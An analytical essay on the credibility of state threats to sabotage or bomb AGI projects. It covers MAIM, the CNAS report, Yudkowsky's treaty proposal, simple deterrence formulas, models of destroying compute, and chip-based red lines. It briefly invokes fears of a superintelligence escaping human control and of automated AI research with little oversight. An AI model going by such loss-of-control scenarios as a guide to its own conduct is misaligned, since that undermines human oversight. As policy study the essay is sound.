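# Would threats to bomb AI projects be believed? The credibility of declared red lines

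## Deterrence, red lines and the proposals to strike AI projects

Since 2023 a handful of analysts have proposed that states declare a limit on the most dangerous AI development and threaten to sabotage or bomb any project that passes it, roughly as states have done with some nuclear programs. The proposals concern projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks, or superintelligence, a system that outdoes people in every field of strategic importance. The analysts fear that the first country to build such a system might use it to dominate everyone else, or that the developers might lose control of it.

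A threat to bomb an AI project is meant to make the strike unnecessary. If the people running the project, or the government behind them, expect a strike once it reaches a certain point, they stop short of that point. This only works if they believe the threat, and they have reasons to doubt it. The target may be a nuclear power, the threatener may not see the project cross the line, and a bombed project may start again somewhere else. Strategists developed most of the tools for judging such threats during the Cold War, in what is called deterrence theory.

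### The basic terms

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by convincing them that the act would hurt them or fail. For example, the United States tries to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by raising the prospect of military intervention and severe economic damage. This example comes from *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *Refining MAIM* assesses one of the proposals described below against standard deterrence theory.

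Compellence means using a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. In November 1990 the UN Security Council gave Iraq until January 15, 1991 to leave Kuwait, which it had invaded, and authorized force if it stayed. Iraq stayed, and a coalition drove it out. Strategists generally think compellence is harder than deterrence, because the target has to give way in public, whereas a deterred state can claim it never meant to act. A threat to bomb an AI laboratory is deterrence if it is meant to keep the laboratory from ever beginning a certain kind of training, and compellence if it is meant to make the laboratory shut down a training run already under way.

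A threat can deter by denial or by punishment. Denial makes an act unlikely to succeed, as when a country arms an ally against invasion. Punishment harms the aggressor even if the act succeeds, as when economic sanctions follow the seizure of territory. MIRI, which gives both examples, notes that strategists often consider denial, where it is credible, more stable and less escalatory. A strike on a data center is mostly denial, since it aims to destroy the project itself. But it would also kill people and destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment on another country's soil, and that country's government may well treat it as punishment or as an act of war.

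A red line is a declared limit, with a stated or implied response for anyone who crosses it. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary". The treaty defines the line fairly clearly but leaves the response open. The best-known proposal for AI describes a range of responses in detail but leaves the line vague.

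MIRI reduces the theory to seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the threatener must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The target must believe that the threatener has both the capability, or technical means, to carry out the threat and the will to do so despite the harm to itself. Together, these two beliefs make up credibility. The threatened harm must outweigh the target's net gain. The target must also respond to incentives, which requires much less than perfect rationality.

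### What there is to strike

Developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, by running a computation for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips. The chips sit in data centers and draw about as much electricity as a town or city. The computation sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An attacker can target the data centers, the chips, the power supply, the weights, or the people who know how to repeat the training.

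The buildings and their power supply are the most exposed, because a large data center and the substation that feeds it cannot move. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument for sabotage, which calls for cyberattacks on foreign AI data centers and kinetic strikes (bombs or missiles) on computing and energy infrastructure. Iran has already attacked such buildings, bombing Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the attacks knocked some American military capabilities offline.

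Ten thousand advanced chips destroyed by a bomb would be hard to replace, because only a few leading fabrication plants in the world can make them. But the owner can spread the chips over many sites from the start, or move them if warned of a strike. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapons program needs enrichment facilities and leaves radiological signatures, whereas AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which already exist in dozens of facilities around the world, and the number is growing.

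A model's weights are data, and a trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save copies as they train, and MIRI points out that they can go back to the last good version after sabotage. A project's staff can scatter, and much of what they know is also known to their colleagues or published in papers.

A strike mainly delays an AI project for as long as the owner needs to replace chips, buildings and power. The delay is longer during training than afterwards, because a finished model needs far less hardware to run than it took to train, and a copy may already be stored somewhere the attacker cannot reach. If the attacker waits for proof that a dangerous system exists, there may no longer be a single site to bomb.

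### From a treaty to an escalation ladder

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, brought the idea to a wide audience in TIME magazine in 2023. He called for an international agreement to stop frontier AI development. If a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, the signatories should, in a passage MIRI quotes, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." The signatories would follow the same rule they enforced on others. MIRI says the scheme assumes that outsiders can monitor for some particular level of AI progress and interrupt it early enough to forestall systems smarter than humans.

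In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. The proposal is partly a description of the present, since they argue that sabotage is easy enough that the AI superpowers already stand in this relation to each other. Their strategy also calls for states to keep advanced AI away from rogue actors and to strengthen their own economies and militaries with it.

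Each power both makes threats and faces them. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that if Beijing overtook the American laboratories and came close to building a superintelligence that could improve itself, Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, whether or not Beijing could control the system. By the same logic, Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would threaten American data centers if the United States came close first.

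The threatened responses form an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through overt cyberattacks and kinetic attacks to broader hostilities that endanger things unconnected with AI. MIRI gives two reasons for climbing the ladder instead of starting at the top. Each step gives the target a chance to back down, and the threatener does not know beforehand which attacks will suffice, so it has to try the milder ones to learn whether it needs the harsher ones. The threat changes from denial to punishment when the attacks move from the AI project to unrelated assets.

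The paper is less exact about what would trigger these responses. It refers to "destabilizing" AI projects, and its appendix lists some critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. In a later post on X, Hendrycks gave a more definite example, an intelligence recursion in which "thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" build their own successors. He expected a recursion to take months, and rivals to be able to notice and disrupt it. MIRI doubts that outsiders could monitor such a red line, or that sabotage would do more than delay. According to the paper, the threat should also help the threatening state learn about the project, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to admit inspectors. Its rivals then need not rely on spies alone to decide whether an attack is justified.

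### The CNAS report of August 2026

The idea of striking AI projects reached the newspapers through a think-tank report that recommends something narrower. *Superpowers and AGI* was published on August 27, 2026, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, served on the national security staff of the Obama administration. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how that would affect the rivalry between the United States and China in four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. Much of the argument plays down the significance of AGI. A country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, power or influence, and might fail. The report also describes China's approach as "messy" and says that AGI does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

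CNAS makes nine recommendations. The most relevant here is a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. CNAS also wants diplomatic channels with China on AI, and a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds of frontier systems. Neither the executive summary nor the list of recommendations mentions a strike.

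Strikes come up in other passages, which the press quoted. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the website Futurism, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes on what a "laggard state" could do about a rival that is ahead. It could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar quotes the passage on the "final option", missiles and bombs, which "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". The quoted words describe a range of options and include a warning about the most dangerous one, but they do not advise anyone to take it. They name neither the laggard nor the leader; Wilkins identifies the laggard as the United States.

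Stokes went a little further at an online event on September 3, where he urged the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the American government to start working out what they would need to know before such actions could be justified. He said policymakers should "work backwards" from the nature of the technology, as an earlier generation had learned the science of nuclear weapons and based policy on it. But such preparation is only part of deterrence. A government that prepares in secret and announces nothing does not deter its rivals, although those that read think-tank papers may draw their own conclusions.

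Chinese media reported CNAS's discussion of strikes. On September 4 the portal China.com ran the headline *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), roughly "'Extremely reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centers". The article's summary is milder and describes CNAS as "openly discussing" such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, had also called striking Chinese data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

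Global Times, a Beijing newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, published an angrier commentary. It likened talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and emphasized CNAS's closeness to official Washington, where Kurt Campbell, one of its founders, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It also misread Stokes's phrase about working backwards to policy as an admission that he had sought influence from the start. Most relevant to deterrence, the commentary said that because China and the United States are nuclear powers, the meaning of such strikes "needs no elaboration", and that China "will not let this fantasy succeed". This implies a counter-threat but doesn't specify a response. Because it comes from a newspaper, it is weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership would do or what it believes about American intentions.

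Each retelling made the exercise sound more like a plan. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, a software-generated summary for a public monitor of AI incidents, calls the strikes a "proposal" and then a "recommendation". Such retellings could affect how a target reads an American red line, because a foreign audience may hear a threat that nobody in office has made.

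### Has any government drawn the line?

All of these proposals come from researchers, businessmen and a former official. In April 2025 MIRI asked why threats or sabotage against AI progress were not already visible, beyond export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Export controls are a form of denial but involve no threat of force. Sixteen months later CNAS was still recommending an exercise to find out when the United States might intervene, along with better ways to track AI progress. That advice would make little sense if Washington already had a settled red line and a way to monitor it. Neither the proposals nor the press coverage of the CNAS report mentions a government that has declared it will attack AI projects past a stated limit, though this does not rule out a private warning or an official statement that these writers missed.

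### Who might threaten whom

The literature is mostly about confrontations between two superpowers, and MIRI explicitly limits its analysis to that case. This is the hardest case for the state making the threat, because the target can rebuild what it loses and can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A weaker nuclear state with little chance of getting superintelligence first gives up little by demanding that nobody build it. The article in TIME mentions Putin as a leader in that position. Such a state may want to stop the leading state more than a close competitor does, while having fewer means of doing so short of nuclear weapons. A treaty coalition of the kind Yudkowsky wants could use more force than any single member, and could truthfully say that it asks of others only what it has accepted itself. But its members would have to agree quickly that someone had crossed the line.

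Targets vary as much. A small state outside a treaty could do little to retaliate unless it had a powerful protector. A private firm abroad has no army, but its data center is on some government's territory, often in a country other than the firm's own. The buildings that Iran hit in March belonged to an American company and stood in two Gulf monarchies. A threat against such a firm is therefore aimed at whichever governments could order it to stop. They may not want to give that order, since MIRI suggests that a state may let its firms continue for fear of hurting its own chance of winning.

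## When a threat to strike is believable

A government whose data centers are threatened has to judge whether the threatening state is able and willing to strike. It can count missiles, but it has to infer will, because a bluff can sound the same as a serious threat. One way to infer will is to ask when a strike would serve the threatening state's interests. That depends partly on capability, since a state whose bombs would achieve little has less reason to accept the consequences of using them.

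### The strike condition

Suppose a rival has crossed the declared line and the threatener knows it. If the threatener backs down, it suffers all the harm it expects from the project, V. It also pays A, the cost of backing down after a threat, such as a leader's loss of face with voters or allies. If it strikes, it removes a share p of the harm and is left with (1 − p)V. It also pays C, the cost of striking, which covers the operation itself, retaliation and the chance of a wider war. Striking is at least as good as backing down when

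(1 − p)V + C ≤ V + A,

which simplifies to

pV + A ≥ C.

The threatener strikes when the harm it prevents plus the embarrassment it avoids is at least as large as its losses from attacking.

In an invented example, a rival's AI project would do the threatener 100 units of harm (V), a strike would prevent half of that harm (p = 0.5), and the threatener would lose 70 units by striking (C). If the threatener loses nothing extra by backing down (A = 0), a strike prevents 50 units of harm but loses 70, so a rival who knows the numbers can ignore the threat. If A is 25, the threatener loses 125 by doing nothing and 120 by striking, so the threat is believable. The two options are equal when A is 20. They would also be equal with A at zero if the strike prevented 70 percent of the harm or if C were only 50.

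In practice the rival doesn't know these numbers and can only estimate the chance, s, that the condition holds. This chance is the threat's credibility.

### The restraint condition

A believable threat can still fail if the rival thinks the prize is worth the risk. Let G be what the rival gains if nobody interferes, and K what the attempt costs it whether or not it succeeds. The threatener detects the project in time with probability d, and having detected it strikes with probability s. A strike therefore comes with probability ds. It takes away the share p of the rival's gain and does added damage L, for example by killing engineers or cutting off a city's power. If holding back is worth zero, the attempt is worth

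G − K − ds(pG + L).

The rival holds back when this is negative, that is, when

ds(pG + L) + K > G.

Suppose G = 100, K = 10, d = 0.6 and p = 0.5, and the rival is certain that detection would lead to a strike, so s = 1. The condition becomes 0.6(50 + L) + 10 > 100. The rival then holds back only if L exceeds 100, which means the added damage must matter more to it than the whole prize. If detection were certain, L would still have to exceed 40. If detection stayed at 0.6 but the rival thought a strike only half as likely, L would have to exceed 250.

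The threatener can't simply promise more damage, because a more destructive attack invites heavier retaliation, which raises C. In the example with a loss of 25 for backing down, C can rise only from 70 to 75 before the threat becomes empty. The threatener therefore needs an attack that does over 100 more damage to the rival but adds no more than 5 to C.

### The trouble with pure denial

Much of the case for sabotage describes it as denial, an attack meant to stop the project and do little else. Set L to zero, and the restraint condition reduces to

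dsp > 1 − K/G.

When K is a tenth of G, the threat of a denial strike deters only if the product of d, s and p exceeds 0.9. If the three chances are equal, each has to be about 0.97. If the threatener has only a 60 percent chance of detecting the project in time, the threat won't deter, even if a strike is certain to follow detection and certain to destroy everything.

A strike would take away little more than restraint would. A rival that holds back ends up without a superintelligence, and so does one that tries and loses its data centers, though it has also wasted K. Since the attempt may succeed, the rival might as well try. In the month the MAIM proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a paper for RAND, an American policy research organization. They argued that halting development and suffering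 an attack would have essentially the same result for a state, "loss of the program".

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the fullest answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They doubt that a state would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences if it expected a strong response, and they argue that the threat is useful even against a state that would. They want to tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all intelligence recursion, so that a rival has a reason to choose safer ones. A rival that races anyway has to spend heavily on protecting its sites, which leaves less for research. If it also hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, it confirms its intentions to other states, which can then consider further steps.

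The best part of this answer is that it ties the threat to one method, so the rival gives up less by holding back. If safer methods would bring the rival 60 of the 100, crossing the line gains it only 40, and with the other numbers unchanged L has to exceed 30 instead of 100. The threatened data centers would also have done the safer work, so their loss counts toward L. But this works only if the forbidden method carries most of the danger, so that the strike condition still holds, and brings only part of the benefit. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that recursion is especially dangerous because humans would barely oversee it. They also call it "the most plausible path to AI dominance", and if the rival agreed, G would be back near 100.

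The argument about protective spending is weaker. Hardening raises K, but it also lowers p. If the rival spends another 20 on hardening and cuts p from 0.5 to 0.2, the added damage needed to deter it falls only from 100 to about 97. However, a strike now prevents only 20 of harm. Even with the 25 the threatener would lose by backing down, that is less than the 70 it would lose by striking, so the threat is no longer believable.

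### How much a strike would remove

The share p depends largely on how quickly the owner could recover. One quantitative model estimates this for attacks on American and Chinese computing power (compute). It starts with the effective compute needed to train a dangerous system, which is the raw amount adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It then projects each country's compute, giving China 9 percent of the world total by the date of the strike. It also projects algorithmic progress, which itself depends on compute because researchers need chips for experiments. A simulated strike removes some of the hardware, and the delay is how much later the country reaches the target because of the strike.

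Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute delays it very little, because the country adds more new compute each year than the year before, and the additions soon exceed what was destroyed. Attacking the chip supply chain, which means a handful of fabrication and packaging plants, gives a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But this works best early on, because by the time governments have seen alarming systems, most of the chips needed to go further are already installed. A combined attack on data centers and chip plants stays effective for longer. The most effective campaign in the model destroys 90 percent of existing compute and then 90 percent of whatever comes online each month, indefinitely.

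In the model, an attack causes a delay of roughly one to five years, but no more than three if it comes in the last year before superintelligence. The victim's government can recover some of that time by taking over the country's surviving compute. Giving nine-tenths of it to the leading project nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

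These results assume that the victim keeps building on schedule. Investors and insurers might well refuse to pay for buildings that an enemy keeps bombing, which would lengthen the delay unless the government stepped in. The model also counts only compute and leaves out attacks on people or on model weights. Finally, it assumes that AI systems speed up research so much that better algorithms soon make up for missing chips. If that assumption is wrong, destroyed hardware would matter for longer.

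The value of p depends on what the threatener fears as well as on the length of the delay. A threatener that fears falling behind, and could catch up in three years, might count a three-year delay as removing nearly all the harm. One that fears anyone's superintelligence escaping control gains only if people use the time to make such systems safe or to agree on a ban. If nothing changes during the delay, the threatener has to strike again and incur C again. It may not get the chance. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reaches superintelligence before an attack could then prevent it.

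Mazarr also thinks the basic threat "just isn't credible" because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The quantitative model has several dozen targets, but each may consist of several buildings and power connections that the attacker has to destroy separately, which narrows the gap between the two figures. In the model, a Chinese first strike is almost infeasible, since China would face more targets with forces less able to fight far from home. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize that the sites are exposed, because the largest data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and most laboratories have lax security.

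Iran's attack on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 showed that even a state that isn't a superpower can hit such buildings. But those sites were just across the Gulf from Iran, and Iran struck them during a conflict that had already begun. Bombing a cluster in Texas or Inner Mongolia in peacetime would be a far harder operation and a graver decision. The attack also wasn't meant to stop anyone from training a frontier model, so it can't be used to estimate how long such a project would take to recover.

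### Making a strike less worthwhile

A possible target can try to lower p in advance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem resilient enough to ride out an attack, so that attacking it looks pointless. They were inspired by the Cold War, when each superpower helped stabilize the nuclear rivalry by making sure that enough of its forces would survive a first strike. In the example above, cutting p from 0.5 to 0.3 leaves the threatener with 30 + 25 = 55 against a cost of 70, so it no longer attacks. The strategy also calls for defenses against the military capabilities that AI gives to adversaries. These would lower V for the United States and so make it less tempted to bomb others.

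Mazarr recommends much the same physical measures, such as hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, and also recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress.

Karl Mueller, one of the two strategists behind the Rideout proposal, discusses three weaknesses of this kind of protection in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). First, the owner has to spend money and accept slower progress up front. Second, one unprotected weak point may make the rest of the protection useless. Third, protection does little against attacks that cost almost nothing. If a cyberattack costs the attacker 1 unit, it is worth trying even with a 2 percent chance of removing a harm of 100 units.

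Rideout and MAIM conflict over p. MAIM depends on p staying high, and its supporters ask states not to harden their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. According to Delaney, a government that wanted mutual sabotage to work would stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity and put data centers in remote places, where destroying them would kill fewer people. Anyone defending such a policy to an American or Chinese leader would have to explain why the country's most valuable technology should remain easy to destroy.

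### What a strike would cost

How much a threatener would lose by striking depends most on who owns the target. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had a nuclear weapon. A small state outside an AI treaty would be in a similar position. If C is only 30 for a strike on such a state, while V and p stay at 100 and 0.5, the threatener has a reason to strike even if it would lose nothing by backing down.

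Nuclear weapons change the calculation by adding a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose a strike on a nuclear power carries a 5 percent risk of a nuclear exchange, which the threatener would count as a loss of 2,000. The expected loss of 100 raises C from 70 to 170. For the threat to be believable, backing down would now have to carry a loss of at least 120, more than the entire harm expected from the project. Thomas Schelling suggested getting around this problem by threatening a rising shared risk of war instead of a deliberate attack.

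In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tended to win. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. How much each side cares about the outcome then matters at least as much as its conventional strength. North Korea has a tiny economy, but the American advantage in weapons has not made it give up its nuclear program. A government that thought its AI project vital could also accept a higher risk of nuclear escalation after a strike.

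C also depends on how the target retaliates. The obvious response to an attack on data centers is to attack the other side's data centers, but Mueller doubts that this would deter a state that is losing the race. Such a state might gladly lose its own data centers to destroy its opponent's more valuable ones. Under the quantitative model, China at least may have reason to hesitate, because a proportionate American counterstrike would leave it even further behind, and an attack on Taiwan's chip plants would cut off chips that China itself uses. Which argument is stronger depends on whether China wants to overtake the United States or only to stop it. The leader has to threaten something beyond AI to deter a rival that only wants to stop it.

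Covert sabotage is less risky for the attacker. Mueller thinks there must be some threshold below which a subtle or deniable attack has little or no potential to provoke a nuclear response, though neither side can know in advance where it is. Attacks small enough to deny may also do less damage, so p tends to fall along with C. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who was responsible, since the prospect of sabotage can deter a rival no matter who carries it out. That works if the rival already expects somebody to attack, but an attack that a state has to deny does little to make that state's own threat believable.

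### How much the threatener has to fear

If V is large enough, almost any loss is worth accepting. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that V is very large. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop new weapons, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. If it instead lost control of its system, other states, including its allies, would be in danger too.

Fearon disputes the part about weapons. To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear forces at once or build a nearly perfect defense against them. He doesn't expect AI to make either possible. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and the attacker could not test it realistically. The defender could use decoys and hidden launchers, randomize its moves, or smuggle warheads into the attacker's country. Fearon therefore thinks getting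 AGI first would not increase a state's military power enough to justify a preemptive attack. He also warns against assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary.

If he is right, nuclear weapons weaken the threat in two ways. The threatener's own arsenal protects it from the worst a rival's AI could do, which lowers V, and the rival's arsenal raises C. He takes no position on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument doesn't address the fear of losing control. But a rival that shared this fear would have little desire to build the system, and one that didn't would probably doubt the threatener's sincerity.

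Mazarr would lower V for a different reason. He expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand incremental steps, unevenly across fields, with many of the benefits taking years to arrive. In that case, no single step would do enough harm to be worth a war. But Mueller emphasizes that the threatener's beliefs matter more than the truth, so a leader who wrongly expects imminent subjugation may still strike. Chinese leaders may not expect subjugation. Mueller thinks they might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then put it to better use themselves, and they might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

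Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios in which such beliefs might lead to war and conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. According to the newsletter Import AI, which quotes a later version of the work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

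Burdette and Demelash also find, more surprisingly, that a state is relatively more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. The strike condition may explain why. A state that already has AGI may be better at finding and destroying a rival's project, which raises p, and better protected against retaliation, which lowers C. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the states that are behind to threaten the leader. The leader's threat may be more believable than theirs, even though they have the most to fear.

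### One attempt to put numbers on it

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and gives each a probability. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China ceases to be a great power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold.

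The 70 percent estimates V as China sees it. The first 60 percent combines the strike condition with a modest test of whether the strike works. Delaney thinks China has strong strategic reasons to attack, but that its leaders and institutions might find it hard to begin. He doubts that the United States would back down, partly because of hardened underground data centers and the possibility that militarists would prevail in Washington.

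These estimates are one analyst's judgments. If each were ten points lower, their product would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39 percent. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, though he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. He also treats each country as a single decision-maker, which he thinks fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the important decisions.

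Delaney's 25 percent is also closer to the chance of successful compellence, in which China attacks and the United States then gives in, than to the chance of successful deterrence. He defines the middle claim as true only if attacks happen and cause a delay. If the United States believed the threat and never raced, the claim would be false even though deterrence had worked perfectly. He mentions this possibility, but his multiplication has no separate term for it.

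### Does a record of bluffing matter?

Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that amounted to little, and that Washington might therefore mistake a real threat for a bluff. Political scientists disagree about whether governments judge threats by whether earlier ones were carried out.

Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that whether a country kept its past threats mostly doesn't affect whether new ones are believed. He said leaders in a crisis ask whether the adversary can carry out its threat without unacceptable losses, and whether it has enough at stake to do so. This is close to comparing pV with C and ignoring history. His evidence includes the Berlin crises. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He issued another ultimatum in 1961 and dropped that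 too. Press found that, despite these unfulfilled threats, American and British officials took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear strength grew.

He also concluded that German leaders judging Britain and France before the Second World War argued mainly about the military balance. That case is less clear, because Hitler told his commanders in August 1939 that their enemies were worms and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had given way the year before.

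Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They statistically analyzed a large number of disputes in which states threatened or used force, and found that countries that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges. They explained that case studies like Press's might miss this effect because those studies look at crises already under way, when leaders have plenty of fresh information about their opponent. Reputation may matter most earlier, when a government is deciding whether to challenge another at all. However, a country may back down because it is weak or cares little about the issue, and that same weakness, rather than its reputation, may attract the next challenger. Statistical controls remove this problem only as far as researchers can measure power and interests.

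For AI projects the earlier stage matters most, because a red line is supposed to stop a rival before there is a crisis, so the statistical findings carry some weight. But there is no known record of AI red lines, so a rival would have to judge by the threatener's conduct in quite different disputes. That record is poor for some of the states most likely to make such threats. Mueller remarks that American and Russian leaders have often declined to follow through on explicit threats over the past decade. If Press is right, a rival would give this little weight and look at what the project threatens and what the threatener would lose by striking.

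A bad record matters least when pV alone exceeds C, because the threatener then wants to strike regardless of what it has said or done before. Mueller points out that carrying out some threats is simply in the threatener's interest. When the target is a small state, pV could well exceed C. Between the United States and China, V would have to be much larger, or C much smaller, than Fearon and Mazarr think likely.

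## Compute and capability thresholds as red lines

The strike condition assumes that a rival has crossed the declared line and that the threatener knows it. This is usually reasonable for an invasion, because it is clear whether troops have crossed the border. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, similarly argue that a state can tolerate enemy nuclear missiles in their silos and knows to respond once they are in the air. They find no equally clear event in AI development.

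A government could set a red line for AI based on at least four things: the number of advanced chips gathered in one place, the computing power used to train a model, the model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and how much AI research AI systems do without people.

### How rivals get around a line

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) studies how states gain from their opponents without provoking a war. He describes a crisis as a contest between a state that sets red lines and a challenger that looks for ways to advance without crossing them. The challenger often acts by fait accompli, taking something at once and leaving the opponent to decide whether to fight over it. One of his cases is the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, in which the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into West Berlin and the Western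 powers flew supplies over the blockade, each leaving the other to fire the first shot.

In Altman's theory, four weaknesses in a line invite this sort of probing. A line is arbitrary if nothing but the declaration separates the last permitted act from the first forbidden one, so a river makes a less arbitrary border than a line of longitude. A line is imprecise if people can dispute where it lies, and incomplete if the challenger can get what it wants by another route. It is unverifiable if the threatener can't establish that anyone has crossed it. Altman has since applied the scheme to nuclear programs, where all four weaknesses are familiar. A ban on separating plutonium is incomplete if the country can enrich uranium instead. India exploited imprecision in 1974 by testing a nuclear device and calling it a peaceful explosion.

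Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an island between two countries or an unclear stretch of border. The vagueness may not have caused the grabs, since states quarrel most over land whose ownership is in doubt. His studies of Berlin and the Cuban missile crisis give better evidence of cause, because they use declassified documents to trace how leaders searched for gaps. However, the American research company NSI (2018) calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" in its slides and warns that a state able to deter open attack may still fail to deter a fait accompli.

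A red line that met all seven conditions on MIRI's checklist would avoid most of these weaknesses, because the rival couldn't get around it and the threatener could monitor it and communicate it clearly. Arbitrariness isn't on the checklist, but it affects another of the conditions, the will to carry out the threat. A government that intends to bomb a rival for taking one more step has to explain to its own officials and allies why that step is worth a war when the previous one wasn't.

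### Counting chips

MIRI concluded from its checklist that deterrence should start earlier, with lines on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. In November 2025, a MIRI team including Aaron Scher and David Abecassis published a draft treaty with such lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition. Anyone who owned a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard data-center chip since 2023, would have to register it and accept monitoring. The treaty would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and further training of an existing model with more than 10²³.

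The limits on chips and on training support each other. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in a training run. At that rate, sixteen of them would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while a cluster of 100,000 would need seven hours. An inspectorate that knows where the large clusters are can therefore worry much less about the small ones. But a large cluster could finish a forbidden run within a working day, and from outside the building the run would look much like any other use of the same machines. Outsiders can check the limit on chips with satellites, customs records and the accounts of the few companies that make chips, but checking the limit on training requires people or devices on the premises.

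If a country breaks the rules or stays outside them, the draft allows what it calls protective actions. These start with measures such as trade restrictions. In extreme circumstances, they extend to cyber sabotage, seizing chips and using military force to destroy AI hardware.

Such an early line forbids or puts under supervision a lot of ordinary activity. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars when new, which is within the budget of a university department or a mid-sized bank. The training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a twentieth of the research institute Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Developers in several countries have trained much larger models since. A government that declared this limit today and threatened to enforce it would be practicing compellence, because it would be demanding that whole companies stop what they already do in public.

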